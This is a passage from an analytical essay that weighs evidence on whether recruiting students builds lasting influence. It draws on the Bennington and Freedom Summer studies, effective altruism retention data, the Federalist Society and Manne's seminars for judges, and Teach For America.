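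Because Newcomb questioned the same people repeatedly, the study is good at showing that attitudes changed and then lasted, but it is weaker at showing why. The women were not randomly assigned to Bennington, and conservative students may have been quicker to leave the college or the study, although Newcomb didn't think this explained his results. He had also joined the Socialist Party a few years earlier, and he helped to organise political groups among the students he was measuring. Some of them may have told a popular teacher what he hoped to hear, though this is unlikely to explain their answers in the 1980s. A liberal woman may have stayed liberal because of her husband, or she may have married him because she was already firmly liberal.

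Political views also persisted outside Bennington. Sears and Funk (1999), in *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, tracked the party loyalty and ideology of 1,272 highly intelligent Americans from about age 30 to retirement, using four questionnaires between 1940 and 1977. The correlation between consecutive questionnaires was about 0.80, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Between the first and the last it was 0.65. If the changes in the three intervals had been independent and permanent, it would have been about 0.8³, or 0.51, so some of the apparent change was probably temporary or noise in the answers. But the data start at about age 30 and miss the years after college, when people change jobs, cities and friends most often.

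A Bennington graduate could also hold liberal opinions and vote for liberal candidates for fifty years without giving up anything for them, while a recruit in office may have to risk a promotion to act on a commitment. Freedom Summer is a better test of commitments that require sacrifice.

### Freedom Summer

In the summer of 1964 about a thousand volunteers went to Mississippi to support the civil rights movement, registering black voters among other work. They were mainly white students from northern universities, according to the French journal Contretemps. White supremacists in the state had beaten and killed black activists for years, and Washington and the national press had taken little notice. The organisers expected more attention if students from Harvard, Yale or Stanford were in danger, particularly students whose parents knew a congressman or an editor. Volunteers also had to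 pay their own way, which favoured the well-off. The organisers therefore wanted connections that the students already had, needed them for only one summer, and gave little thought to what the volunteers would do later in life.

The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the application forms of 720 people who went and 241 "no-shows", whom the organisers had accepted but who withdrew before leaving. The no-shows make a much better comparison than students in general, because they had wanted to go too, and the forms recorded what both groups were like beforehand. Even so, those who went already belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other volunteers.

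*The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989) compares 212 volunteers with 118 no-shows, using questionnaires that McAdam sent out about twenty years after Freedom Summer. Most of the volunteers had kept their political commitments, although newspapers liked to say that the radicals of the sixties had sold out and become yuppies. The volunteers had been more active than the no-shows before 1964, the gap widened afterwards, and they were still more active two decades later. They were also more likely to belong to political organisations. Those who had kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active.

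McAdam used regression to separate the effect of the summer from the earlier differences. According to *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, an essay on his results, going to Mississippi had by far the largest coefficient of any significant factor, at about 5. The coefficients are hard to compare, though, because going is a yes-or-no variable and some of the others were counts, such as the number of volunteers a person was in contact with in 1970. Contact in 1970 may also be partly a result of staying active. A regression based on application forms also can't fully adjust for courage, which probably affected both who went and who was still protesting in 1980.

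The survey is also missing many replies. The 212 volunteers equal 29 per cent of the 720 in the files, and the 118 no-shows equal 49 per cent of the 241. If volunteers who had lost interest in politics were harder to trace or less willing to answer, the survey overstates how many stayed active. The comparison still makes it unlikely that youthful commitment always wears off, but recruiters cannot use it to estimate what share of their recruits would stay committed.

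The volunteers' careers count against the influence rationale. They spent less of the 1960s in education than the no-shows did, started full-time work later and earned less, partly because they looked for jobs in activism. They married at the same rate but divorced more. McAdam's 1988 book, as quoted in Milan's *Personal costs of activism*, describes them as "for the most part, unrepentant leftists in an era dominated by the right". They kept their commitment and ended up further from power, perhaps because of it. If that is typical, a movement would overestimate its future influence by multiplying the retention rate of its most devoted members by the chance that its most successful members reach high office.

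Freedom Summer also changed the volunteers' aims. The summer "effectively resocialized and radicalized the volunteers", McAdam wrote in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, and many went on to the more radical movements of the late sixties. This should slightly worry a recruiter who wants people to hold one particular position for decades. Other programmes for idealistic graduates may not have such strong effects in any direction. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach For America* reports that McAdam later lectured on a "curious contrast" between that programme and Freedom Summer.

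### How long people stay in effective altruism

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours collected the available dropout figures for EA in *More empirical data on value drift* (2020). He counted people as dropouts if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on paths it commonly considers high-impact. The table gives most of his estimates, some of which use other definitions.

| Group | Counted as lost | Loss | Period |
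|---|---|---|---|
| "50% donors" | No longer at that level | 7 of 16 (44%) | 5 years |
| "10% donors" | No longer at that level | 14 of 22 (64%) | 5 years |
| CEA's 2011 team | Dropped out | 3 of 17 (18%) | 9 years |
| All guests at a 2014 CEA retreat | Dropped out | 10 of 69 (14%) | 6 years |
| Speakers at that retreat | Dropped out | 1 of 24 (4%) | 6 years |
| EA Survey respondents, 2014 | Missing from the 2018 survey | about 40% | 4 years |
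| People with the largest career changes 80,000 Hours had recorded | Dropped out | 0 of about 27 | about 2 years |

The first two rows come from Joey Savoie's *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*. The percentages roughly measure how much EA mattered in someone's life, so a person working long hours for an EA charity could be a "50% donor" without donating half their salary. Savoie used a convenience sample of people he knew. Most of the "50% donors" who fell away dropped only to the 10% level, and about two of the 16 left completely.

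The survey figure is the broadest and the least direct. About 1,500 people took the EA Survey in 2014, but only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* explains the weaknesses of this comparison. Some people may stay in the movement but skip the later survey, which makes losses look too high. Others may have joined early but answered only the later survey, which hides some of the people who left. Rethink Priorities also tried matching email addresses, and found just 15 per cent of the 2015 respondents again in 2018. However, only 27 per cent of those who gave an address in 2017 gave the same one a year later. Three quarters of the movement surely did not leave in a year, so this method mostly measures people changing addresses or losing interest in surveys.

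Todd thought that friends and colleagues in effective altruism (EA) were the biggest influence on who stayed, which fits the findings about the Bennington women's husbands and the Freedom Summer volunteers who kept in touch. He guessed that over five years 10 per cent of the 500 or so most committed and best-connected people would leave or become less involved, as would 30 per cent of enthusiastic members without many friends or colleagues in the movement. He warned that these numbers were not robust, that most members were under 35, and that EA had not yet been through a major scandal.

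The scandal came in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. *Updates on community health survey results* reports that in a later survey, 46 per cent of respondents wanted the effective altruism community to change more than it already had because of FTX. Their trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than it had been just after the collapse. People who had already left the community in disgust were unlikely to have taken the survey.

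The best recent figures come from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give a tenth of their income to effective charities. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, finds that 59 per cent of pledgers record a donation in their first year and about 30 per cent do so five years later, after which the share barely falls. The organisation encourages members to record their donations but does not require it, so some might give without recording it. About one in ten replied to a first survey of non-recorders, and 28 of those 48 said they had given in 2023. Whitfield then followed up with 50 of those who had not replied. Six reported giving nothing, and two said they had given but did not say how much. Extrapolating from this tiny sample, he estimated that about 40 per cent of active pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year.

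### What annual losses leave after 20 years

If a constant fraction *a* of the remaining recruits drops out each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *a*)ᵗ. Three annual rates roughly span the EA estimates. Todd's combined figure for the more engaged groups, about 15 per cent over five years, is equivalent to 3 per cent a year. His 30 per cent for less connected enthusiasts over the same period is equivalent to 7 per cent a year, and the survey's 40 per cent over four years is equivalent to 12 per cent a year. The last column applies each rate to the 80 students a year that ten groups would recruit if they met CEA's target.

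| Annual loss | Left after 5 years | After 10 | After 20 | Of 80 recruits, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 44 |
| 7% | 70% | 48% | 23% | 19 |
| 12% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 6 |

These losses reduce the value of slow routes to influence far more than that of quick ones, because someone who reaches the Senate at 45 must keep their convictions for 22 years longer than someone who becomes a congressional staffer at 23. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and no loss of conviction, the Senate seat must be worth about 210 staff careers. If conviction is lost at 3 per cent a year, the seat must be worth about 410, at 7 per cent about 1,040, and at 12 per cent about 3,500.

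A constant rate of loss is probably too pessimistic, especially at the high end. Any intake includes some people who will lose interest within a year or two and others who will stay for life, so the annual rate of loss falls as the first group leaves. The Giving What We Can data show this pattern. Todd also expected it. In one illustration, he supposed that 10 per cent of the most engaged members would leave in the first five years, 7 per cent of the remainder in the next five, and 15 per cent of those still left over the following twenty. If that last loss is spread evenly, about 77 per cent remain after 20 years.

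Some people who leave a movement may come back. Jennings and Stoker (2004), in *Social Trust and Civic Engagement across Time and Generations*, followed American school leavers from 1965 into middle age. Their involvement in voluntary groups dropped sharply after school and slowly recovered, and the effect of having joined groups at school grew stronger as they approached middle age. Counting active people at 25 might therefore miss those who would be active again at 45. But they were returning to civic life in general, whereas a movement needs people to return to its own cause.

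### Leaving, lapsing and changing sides

A single retention rate does not distinguish between three kinds of loss. Some recruits leave. They are the easiest to count, and their leaving usually does the movement no harm beyond the money it spent on them. Others stay in name only. If Whitfield's estimate is right, about 60 per cent of active pledgers gave nothing to highly effective charities in 2023 but had not withdrawn their pledge. Most of those who answered his follow-up said they meant to give later or lacked the income, so it would be unfair to call all of them lapsed. But a movement that relied on its membership list would count more than twice as many donors as it had.

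The third group take on the aims of their employer. A civil servant might join a finance ministry to work on long-term risks, be promoted for defending the ministry's budget, and after fifteen years sincerely believe that defending it is the best thing she can do for the long term. She would still go to the movement's conferences, and her job would sound important. By Todd's definition she would not have dropped out, because that requires both disengaging and changing path, and she would tick the box for "highly engaged" in good faith. Detecting the change would require comparing her decisions with those of colleagues whom the movement never recruited, which none of the EA estimates does.

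The Bennington study gives some reason to expect this kind of loss. The students who changed most were involved in college life and respected there, and they moved towards the college's prevailing views. A ministry or a company is also a reference group, and it controls salaries and promotions. The Bennington women could choose husbands and friends who agreed with them, whereas a junior official mostly can't choose her superiors.

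### Recruiting people who want power

Bennington gives a little support to the worry that recruiting for influence attracts careerists. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb report that the college's liberal students were more concerned with "theory and harmony", while the conservatives were more likely to be interested in economics and power. At this one small college ninety years ago, then, the students most open to the new ideas were not the ones most interested in power.

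Defenders reply that a programme can screen for commitment. McAdam's files suggest how, because applicants' past actions and existing contacts helped to predict who would go to Mississippi. The danger also screened people out, and a quarter of the accepted applicants in his files withdrew. A debating-society president who has spent two years of Saturdays on dull work for the cause is a better choice than one who interviews well.

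Screening has to be very good because promotion also selects people, and it may favour careerists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 applicants are committed and 70 mainly want a career. A decent screen admits 80 per cent of the committed applicants and 30 per cent of the careerists, which makes 24 committed recruits and 21 careerists. If the careerists are three times as likely to reach high office, because they make fewer sacrifices on the way, only 28 per cent of those who get there will be committed, slightly less than the 30 per cent among applicants. To raise that share just above half, the screen would have to reject 90 per cent of careerists rather than 70.

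The factor of three is a guess, and ambition and commitment often go together. But if careerists have any advantage in promotion, the people who reach office will be less committed than the people the programme admitted. A student also can't show how she will behave when a cabinet post depends on dropping the cause, because she hasn't yet faced that choice. A recruiter could partly avoid this problem by spending little on each student and saving most of the money for those who by 30 have turned down a better job for the cause.

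## Law: the Federalist Society and the economics seminars for judges

From the 1970s on, American conservatives tried to change federal law by organising law students and teaching economics to sitting judges. People who argue that a campus group can end up shaping a branch of government most often cite the students' organisation, the Federalist Society. The law professor Henry Manne started the seminars for judges in 1976. They are much less well known, but the evidence about their effects is better.

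### From student chapters to the Supreme Court

*The Federalist Society's Influence on the Federal Judiciary* (Scherer and Miller, 2008) traces the society to a chapter at Yale Law School in 1980 and a second at the University of Chicago a year later. The society became a national non-profit in 1982. Its founders, Steven Calabresi at Yale and David McIntosh and Lee Liberman at Chicago, wanted a counterweight to the liberal views prevailing in law schools. According to the Yale Daily News article *How the Federalist Society shaped America's judiciary* (2024), they meant to create a place for debate across the political spectrum, and Calabresi says that none of them "had any idea how large it would eventually grow to be". In a slightly more ambitious 1982 proposal, they hoped that well-argued conservative ideas would lead others to question liberal positions "being presented as the law". The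 proposal is quoted by the political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the conservative legal movement Scherer and Miller draw on. Neither Scherer and Miller nor the Yale Daily News mentions a plan to fill the courts.

Most Federalist Society members favour some form of originalism, the view that judges should give the words of the Constitution the meaning they had when they became law. The society doesn't bring cases or take positions on policy, and its student chapters mostly hold talks and debates. Komatsu and Collins (2025), in *The consistency of Federalist Society-affiliated U.S. supreme court justices*, explain that the chapters give conservative students a place to meet and let the society try to attract moderates and even some liberals. Debates probably help because students can attend without declaring a side. The society now has a chapter at every law school affiliated with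 the American Bar Association, not only at the selective universities that educate so many senior judges.

An ambitious member often starts with a clerkship, a year or so of research and drafting for a judge, and then becomes a government lawyer. Teles describes how the first members got into government. Michael Horowitz, an official in Ronald Reagan's budget office, contacted the founders and introduced them to people in the administration. Edwin Meese, who became attorney general in 1985, promoted lawyers with ties to the society. By 1986 all twelve assistant attorneys general had such ties, and the three founders had policy jobs in the Justice Department. Under the next president, George H. W. Bush, Liberman was deputy White House counsel and reportedly played a large part in choosing judges. She had been a student organiser less than a decade before Bush took office, and her staff job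 gave her influence over the courts long before anyone from a student chapter could have joined the Supreme Court.

When Bill Clinton became president in 1993, Federalist Society members lost their route into the executive branch. But judges with ties to the society kept hiring its young lawyers as clerks, so the next Republican president, George W. Bush, had plenty of experienced candidates to choose from in 2001.

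Seven Supreme Court justices have had ties to the society, but four of them finished law school before it was founded in 1982, so it could not have recruited them as students. Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito graduated from Yale Law School in 1974 and 1975, and John Roberts graduated from Harvard in 1979. Antonin Scalia was a professor in his forties when he advised the Chicago chapter. Of the six affiliated justices now on the court, only Brett Kavanaugh, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett studied law after the society was founded, and they joined the court 28, 26 and 23 years after graduating. Affiliated justices have held a majority since Kavanaugh's confirmation in 2018, 36 years after the society's founding.

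Amanda Hollis-Brusky, another political scientist, calls the society a "political epistemic network", meaning a group of experts who share beliefs and work to turn them into policy. In her 2015 book, as Lynch summarises it in *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices*, she argues that members supply conservative judges with legal arguments, often in briefs to the Supreme Court, and that the society acts as a credential for lawyers who want to become judges. It is also an audience for sitting judges, who care what their friends and admirers think of their rulings. On this account, the student chapters are where lawyers join a network that they belong to for life.

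### Whether members decide cases differently

Liberal campaigners had long claimed that the society's judges were more conservative than other Republican appointees. Scherer and Miller tested this claim on the federal appeals courts, which sit between the trial courts and the Supreme Court. They counted a judge as a member if the judge had told the Senate so or had been identified as one in at least two newspaper articles. They compared votes in disputes over states' rights (229 votes) and on defendants' requests to exclude evidence from police searches (923 votes). The table gives the predicted chance that a judge in the ideological middle of each president's appointees would cast a conservative vote.

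| Appointed by | Type of case | Non-member | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | States' rights | 70% | 94% |
| George W. Bush | States' rights | 66% | 93% |
| George H. W. Bush | Police searches | 42% | 78% |
| George W. Bush | Police searches | 41% | 78% |

The equivalent figures for Clinton's appointees are 37 per cent on states' rights and 34 per cent on searches. In search cases, Republican appointees outside the society voted much more like Clinton's judges than like the society's members. Scherer and Miller looked only at cases in which the judges disagreed with one another or overturned the court below, so the differences would be smaller in everyday cases.

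Komatsu and Collins analysed almost 25,000 Supreme Court votes from 1986 to 2022. Justices affiliated with the Federalist Society were 11 percentage points more likely than other Republican appointees to vote conservatively, even after adjustment for each justice's ideology. Unlike standard statistical models of voting, the model they used allowed some justices to be more predictable than others, and they found that affiliated justices also voted more consistently.

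Lynch tracked how justices' voting changed over time, using scores for each term that run from about −4.5 (very liberal) to 4.2 (very conservative). Republican appointees outside the society moved left by an average of 0.07 points a year, while affiliates moved right by 0.05. At those rates, the two groups would move 2.4 points apart over 20 years. Among the affiliates, Alito went from 1.4 in his first term to 2.5 sixteen years later. Lynch attributes the pattern to group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme together. But affiliates drifted no faster when more of them sat on the Court, which somewhat weakens this explanation unless the group influencing them is outside the Court.

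The Supreme Court results rest on only 15 justices. The Republican appointees without ties to the society all joined the Court in 1990 or earlier, and every Republican appointee since then has had ties. This makes it hard to separate the effect of affiliation from other changes in Republican politics over the same years. Lynch adjusts for the date of each term, but has no recent Republican justice from outside the society to compare with Gorsuch or Barrett.

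Some evidence also conflicts with the idea of a bloc that moves steadily right. *The dynamics of ideology drift among U.S. Supreme Court justices* finds that Roberts has tended to shift towards the centre. In *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2026) compared rulings with public opinion. They found that the Court became more moderate in 2023, after the backlash against its decision to end the national right to abortion, although the same justice was at its ideological midpoint.

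Even if members do vote differently, the society may not have changed their views. Conservative lawyers may be drawn to the society, which Scherer and Miller call attraction, or joining may make lawyers more conservative, which they call conversion. To tell which, researchers would need to compare judges' decisions before and after they joined, but presidents usually pick these judges because they are already members, so there are usually no earlier decisions to compare. The search cases suggest attraction, because Republicans had wanted judges who were tough on crime since Richard Nixon's presidency, and lawyers didn't need the society's student debates to learn that view. A university recruiter hopes for conversion, but if the society mostly attracted people who already agreed with it, most of its effect must have come from making them easy to find and promote.

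### What the society had besides students

Above all, the Republican Party wanted what the society offered. Republicans wanted judges who would reverse liberal precedents, and originalism gave those judges a respectable argument. In 1988 the Justice Department issued guidelines instructing federal prosecutors to use originalist arguments wherever possible and listing precedents to attack, including the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade*. An equally talented student group whose ideas no party wanted would have had nobody in government to give its graduates these jobs.

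People from the society also came to control much of the selection of judges. *Political Control of America's Courts* describes how George W. Bush reduced the ABA's role and gave the society more influence. More than two-thirds of his first-term nominees to the appeals courts were members. Before the 2016 election, Donald Trump published a list of possible justices. Leonard Leo, then the society's executive vice president, helped draw it up, according to a press report republished by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group. An article in El Obrero calls the list a strategic choice because it reassured conservative and evangelical voters who had doubts about Trump. Of the first 30 appeals judges he appointed, 25 were or had been members of the society. Another report on the center's website says many of the lawyers who vetted his candidates were also current or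 former members.

Senators also use Federalist Society membership as an easy signal about nominees. Bird and McGee analysed 35,602 votes on judicial nominations between 1991 and 2020 and found that affiliation made Republican senators more likely than Democrats to support a nominee. Citing their work, Lynch reports that affiliation made little difference to a nominee's chance of confirmation before 2017 but has since raised that chance by roughly 20 per cent. About 30 per cent of appeals judges are now active members.

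Federal judges also serve for life. Supreme Court justices now stay for about a quarter of a century, so one successful appointment can affect the law through six presidential terms. Federal judges never have to face voters or win over a new minister, so they avoid some of the usual pressures to compromise.

The conservative legal movement promoted people who stuck to the cause, so careerists had little reason to drop it. Komatsu and Collins describe members learning that advancing the group's interests also advances their own, first through clerkships and government jobs and later through invitations and praise. A careerist would therefore behave much like a believer, at least until the rewards changed. This removes much of the need to screen out the ambitious, but only for a movement that already controls many promotions. Komatsu and Collins also mention holidays and gifts that two justices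 accepted from wealthy conservatives, though they can't tell from their voting data whether these affected a decision.

### Whether presidents would have found similar judges anyway

Republican presidents might well have appointed conservatives without the society's help. Reagan chose Scalia and Robert Bork, both well-known scholars whom he could have found through their published work. Thomas, Alito and Roberts had all worked in his administration, so later presidents could judge them by their records there. If the society mainly attracted lawyers who were already conservative, they would have held those views without it, and some other group would probably have introduced them to one another.

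But presidents who wanted conservative justices had often failed to get them. Since 1982 Republican presidents have nominated only three people to the Supreme Court who had no ties to the society. Anthony Kennedy became the swing vote, David Souter often sided with the liberals, and Harriet Miers withdrew after Republicans questioned whether she was conservative enough. Souter was Bush's first choice even though Liberman and her boss, the White House counsel C. Boyden Gray, were both members of the society. Later presidents looked for candidates who were members themselves. They might have chosen more carefully after Souter anyway, but the society made that much easier.

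Komatsu and Collins's figures can give a rough idea of the effect's size. Almost 25,000 votes over 37 terms and nine seats come to about 75 votes per justice a year. A gap of 11 points is then about eight votes a year, or roughly 200 over 25 years. If the president would have found an equally conservative justice half the time without the society, its contribution falls to about 100 votes per justice, and only those in close cases would have changed a result. If he would always have found one, the contribution is zero. In the UMass Amherst press release *Sweeping Analysis of Votes Shows Distinct Pattern Among Federalist Society Supreme Court*, Komatsu says that the society "has been extremely successful in ensuring that the Supreme Court reflects its values". The paper is more cautious and calls its focus descriptive.

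The society may have had more influence through ideas than through appointments. Hollis-Brusky argues that its members made novel readings of the Constitution respectable. A president can find conservative lawyers to appoint, but they can't apply a theory that nobody has worked out. Professors and practising lawyers who never became judges did much of that work, so a count of judges leaves it out.

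### The break with Trump

In May 2025, the day after a trade court ruled against his tariffs, Trump complained on social media that the society had given him bad advice on judicial nominations, and called Leo a "sleazebag". That July the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee Emil Bove, one of his former defence lawyers, to an appeals court. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the emergency-powers law Trump had relied on did not authorise the tariffs. Of the affiliated justices, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett ruled against the president, and Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

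For the society this was hardly a failure, since it favors limited government and teaches that judges should follow the text whoever benefits. Trump had expected something else from the judges he appointed, but two of them were among the three affiliates who ruled against him. The even split also shows the limits of a shared method, since people recruited for their principles may disagree decades later when they apply those principles to an important question.

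The quarrel matters more for future appointments. The society supplied candidates to presidents who wanted originalists, and a president who wants personal loyalty may look elsewhere. If that lasts, membership will do less for an ambitious student's career, and the chapters may lose members who joined mainly to get ahead. The society's existing judges will keep their posts regardless, a large advantage over a movement whose people hold political jobs.

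### The seminars for sitting judges

Manne's Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught two-week courses in law and economics to people who already had power. It ran once or twice a year from 1976 to 1998, and 40 per cent of federal judges had attended by 1990. Law and economics analyses legal rules by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. For example, a court using this approach would compare the cost of preventing an accident with the harm multiplied by its probability.

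*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) describes the programme and estimates its effects. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the money. Manne wrote to eleven large companies, stressing the likely benefit for antitrust law, and each gave $10,000. The institute paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, a prominent advocate of free markets, and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. Judges appointed by Democrats also attended, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, called the teaching "far more intense than the Florida sun". But one regular instructor recalled that Manne gave the liberal economists harmless topics, such as supply and demand.

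Manne worried that people would think he picked judges to please his donors, so he admitted them in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than he had room for, and some waited for a later session. This helped researchers greatly because it made the year a judge attended partly a matter of chance.

Suppose that two judges sit on the same court and one attends in 1980 and the other in 1984. If the first judge's votes shift after 1980 and the second judge's don't, the course is a plausible reason. Ash and colleagues applied this comparison to everyone who attended. In simplified form, their model is

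vote = judge's usual tendency + court's average that year + γ × attended + error,

where "attended" is 0 before the course and 1 afterwards, and γ (gamma) is the effect they wanted to estimate. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should have similar ones. The data included about 200,000 appeals cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards.

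After the course, appeals judges used about 0.3 standard deviations more economic language in their opinions, but not more statistical language. They became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment. Trial judges became about six points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was eight points for non-drug crimes and four for drug crimes, though the increase for drug crimes could have been due to chance. This pattern fits the teaching, since Friedman always began by arguing for legalising recreational drugs.

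Human coders had labelled each vote in a smaller set of cases as liberal or conservative. In the economics cases, the estimated shift towards conservative votes ranged from 5 to 30 points, and most of the estimates were imprecise. Ash and colleagues used the lowest estimate to work out the effect on the appeals courts as a whole. Because 40 per cent of judges attended, a 5-point shift among them would raise conservative voting by two points overall. That would be a tenth of the 20-point rise between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, a remarkable effect for a two-week course.

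### Objections to the study

The queue for places limited Manne's choice of judges, but judges still chose when to apply. A judge might have signed up because he or she was already turning against regulation. Votes on labour and environmental agencies show some sign of this, since attenders' voting was already changing significantly in the three years before the course. This earlier trend disappears in several reasonable versions of the analysis, while the main effect remains, but Ash and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that the judges were already becoming more conservative.

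The main analysis leaves out judges who never attended, because their decisions differed from attenders' before the course and were changing at a different rate, which makes them a poor comparison group. It therefore doesn't show how those judges would have responded to the course. When Ash and colleagues included them, the effect on language was no longer significant, but the effects on regulation and sentencing held. The main analysis also gives each judge equal weight in each year. If each case counts equally instead, so that busy courts dominate, the results for language and regulation don't hold.

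Ash and colleagues also weakened or dropped several claims as they revised the study. In 2017 they reported that the training predicted some decisions better than a judge's party did. Their March 2019 draft described "extensive spillovers" to judges who merely sat alongside a graduate of the course, but the final version reports little evidence of them. Their 2022 summary said that trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement. The published summary omits this, and the estimates, from about 100 cases, are mostly too noisy to be useful. These revisions are a reason to trust the surviving results more than the early headlines.

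Manne himself claimed a smaller effect than any of the drafts did. He thought the seminars' effect was diffuse and did not bear directly on how judges decided cases, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. He had good reason to say so, because business was paying for the judges' hotel rooms.

### Students compared with sitting judges

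A judge who took Manne's course could apply it to the next case. By contrast, Kavanaugh joined an appeals court 16 years after law school, Gorsuch 15 and Barrett 20. At the 5 per cent discount rate used for the Senate, a 15-year wait halves the value of a recruit, before allowing for recruits whose beliefs change.

The seminars' greatest advantage was the certainty of reaching people in office, since everyone Manne taught was already a judge. By contrast, the Federalist Society has about 90,000 members, who include 30 per cent of the roughly 180 appeals judges. That is 54 people, or about one member in 1,700. A member's chance of becoming an appeals judge over a whole career is higher, at about one in 830 if a typical judge sits for 20 years of a 40-year career. AI policy fellowships partly share the seminars' certainty because they place people directly in government jobs.

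A comparison that favours the students would assume that the society caused the whole 27-point gap between George W. Bush's member and non-member judges on states' rights, and that the course moved a judge by only 5 points, the lowest estimate. The effect per student member is then 0.27 × 0.48 / 830, or about 0.00016, where 0.48 is the discount for a 15-year wait. The effect per trained judge is 0.05, about 320 times as large. If the former student went on to influence five times as many cases, the ratio would still be 64. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two gaps come from different kinds of case. It also ignores everything that members do as clerks, professors and government lawyers, which may be most of what the society achieves.

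The Federalist Society spends around $28 million a year, or about $300 a member, which comes to nearly $100,000 for 320 members. Putting one judge up in a hotel for a two-week economics seminar surely cost far less. The seminars could be cheap because the government had already chosen the judges and was paying their salaries. That also limited the seminars' growth, since there were fewer than 900 federal appeals and trial judges to teach.

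It is less clear that the course changed judges deeply. Its effect on their language faded in the long run, though its effect on their votes in regulatory cases was more stable. Manne's centre kept in touch with its graduates by post and invited them to further workshops, so some of the apparent effect of the two-week course may come from years of contact. The justices in the Federalist Society's network, by contrast, became more conservative the longer they served. But they were probably already believers when they joined the court, whereas Manne influenced judges who had mostly come to learn some economics.

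His method also limited what he could teach. Ash and colleagues think judges, as sceptical professionals, would have seen through a plainly partisan course, and that economics persuaded them because it was a serious discipline with its own standards. A movement could copy this only if it could teach experienced officials something they would find useful whether or not they shared its aims. It would also have to accept that they might use it for other purposes. The Federalist Society's approach suits a cause that needs people to hold an unpopular position for decades, provided that someone in power wants to appoint them.

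The two efforts also helped each other. Republican-appointed judges were more likely to join the Federalist Society if they had taken Manne's course. The society added a division for practising lawyers, professors and judges in 1985, three years after its founding.

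## Schools policy: Teach For America

Unlike the Federalist Society, Teach For America (TFA) has long said openly that it recruits graduates partly for the positions they may hold later. Wendy Kopp proposed the organisation in her undergraduate thesis at Princeton. It received 2,500 applications for 500 places in 1990, its first year. TFA looks for recent graduates with good academic records and signs of leadership, trains them for a summer and sends them to teach for two years in schools in poor areas. School districts employ the teachers.

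TFA became a fashionable choice at selective universities. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, report that 12 per cent of Ivy League seniors applied in 2010, when more than 46,000 people competed for just over 4,000 places. Nearly one in five Harvard seniors applied in the years before 2013, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard alumni reflect on their Teach for America experiences*. TFA also drew many applicants from historically black colleges, including one in five seniors at Spelman College in 2010.

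Recruitment later fell sharply. In *Teach For America's New CEO* (Hess, 2026), Aneesh Sohoni, the chief executive since 2025, says that the incoming group of teachers has grown by 43 per cent over the past three years. TFA now also finds candidates through Ignite, a fellowship in which undergraduates tutor schoolchildren for five hours a week (Education Week, 2026).

### Teachers now, leaders later

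TFA wants its teachers to help their pupils, and it wants alumni who have finished their two years to change education from whatever careers they enter. In 2011 its website promised to turn alumni into "lifelong leaders for fundamental change, regardless of their professional sector" (quoted in Higgins et al., Education Next, 2011). This states the influence rationale about as plainly as CEA's definition of top universities does. TFA also spends money on this goal through a spin-off, Leadership for Educational Equity, which trains alumni for careers in policy and helps them campaign for office. By the start of 2014 the spin-off had nearly 60 staff and a budget of $3.9 million a year, according to Education Week (2014).

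TFA's direct effect on pupils is easier to measure. In an experiment that Dobbie and Fryer cite, pupils randomly assigned to TFA teachers scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.04 higher in reading than pupils with other teachers. A later experiment on secondary maths, *Supplying Disadvantaged Schools with Effective Teachers* (2016), found a gain of 0.07 standard deviations over a school year. These gains are modest but respectable for beginners with a few weeks of training, and they don't depend on whether TFA teachers later hold senior jobs.

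An organisation that can already help pupils directly has reason to care about leaders too, because they affect many more pupils. As a rough illustration, suppose a TFA teacher has 25 pupils a year and raises each one's maths score by 0.15 standard deviations. Over two years, the gains total 7.5 standard deviations (25 × 2 × 0.15). A superintendent who raised scores by only 0.01 standard deviations in a district of 50,000 pupils would add 500, as much as about 67 such teachers. But a superintendent who lowered scores by the same amount would cancel out those teachers' gains.

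### How the cutoff comparisons work

People who join TFA already differ from people who don't, so a simple comparison of alumni with other graduates would partly measure whom TFA attracts. From 2007, TFA combined each finalist's interview marks into a single score and mostly offered places to people above a cutoff, which let researchers compare applicants just above it with those just below. These applicants are nearly identical, and which of them gets in is close to luck. Interviewers couldn't easily raise a favourite above the cutoff, because they scored people months before TFA knew how many places it would have.

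The cutoff was not strict. Staff looked again at borderline applicants, and about a fifth of the people TFA selected turned it down. In Dobbie and Fryer's data, scoring just above the cutoff instead of just below it raised the chance of serving by about 36 percentage points. To get the effect of serving itself, researchers divide by that jump:

effect of serving = (average outcome just above − average outcome just below) / (share serving just above − share serving just below).

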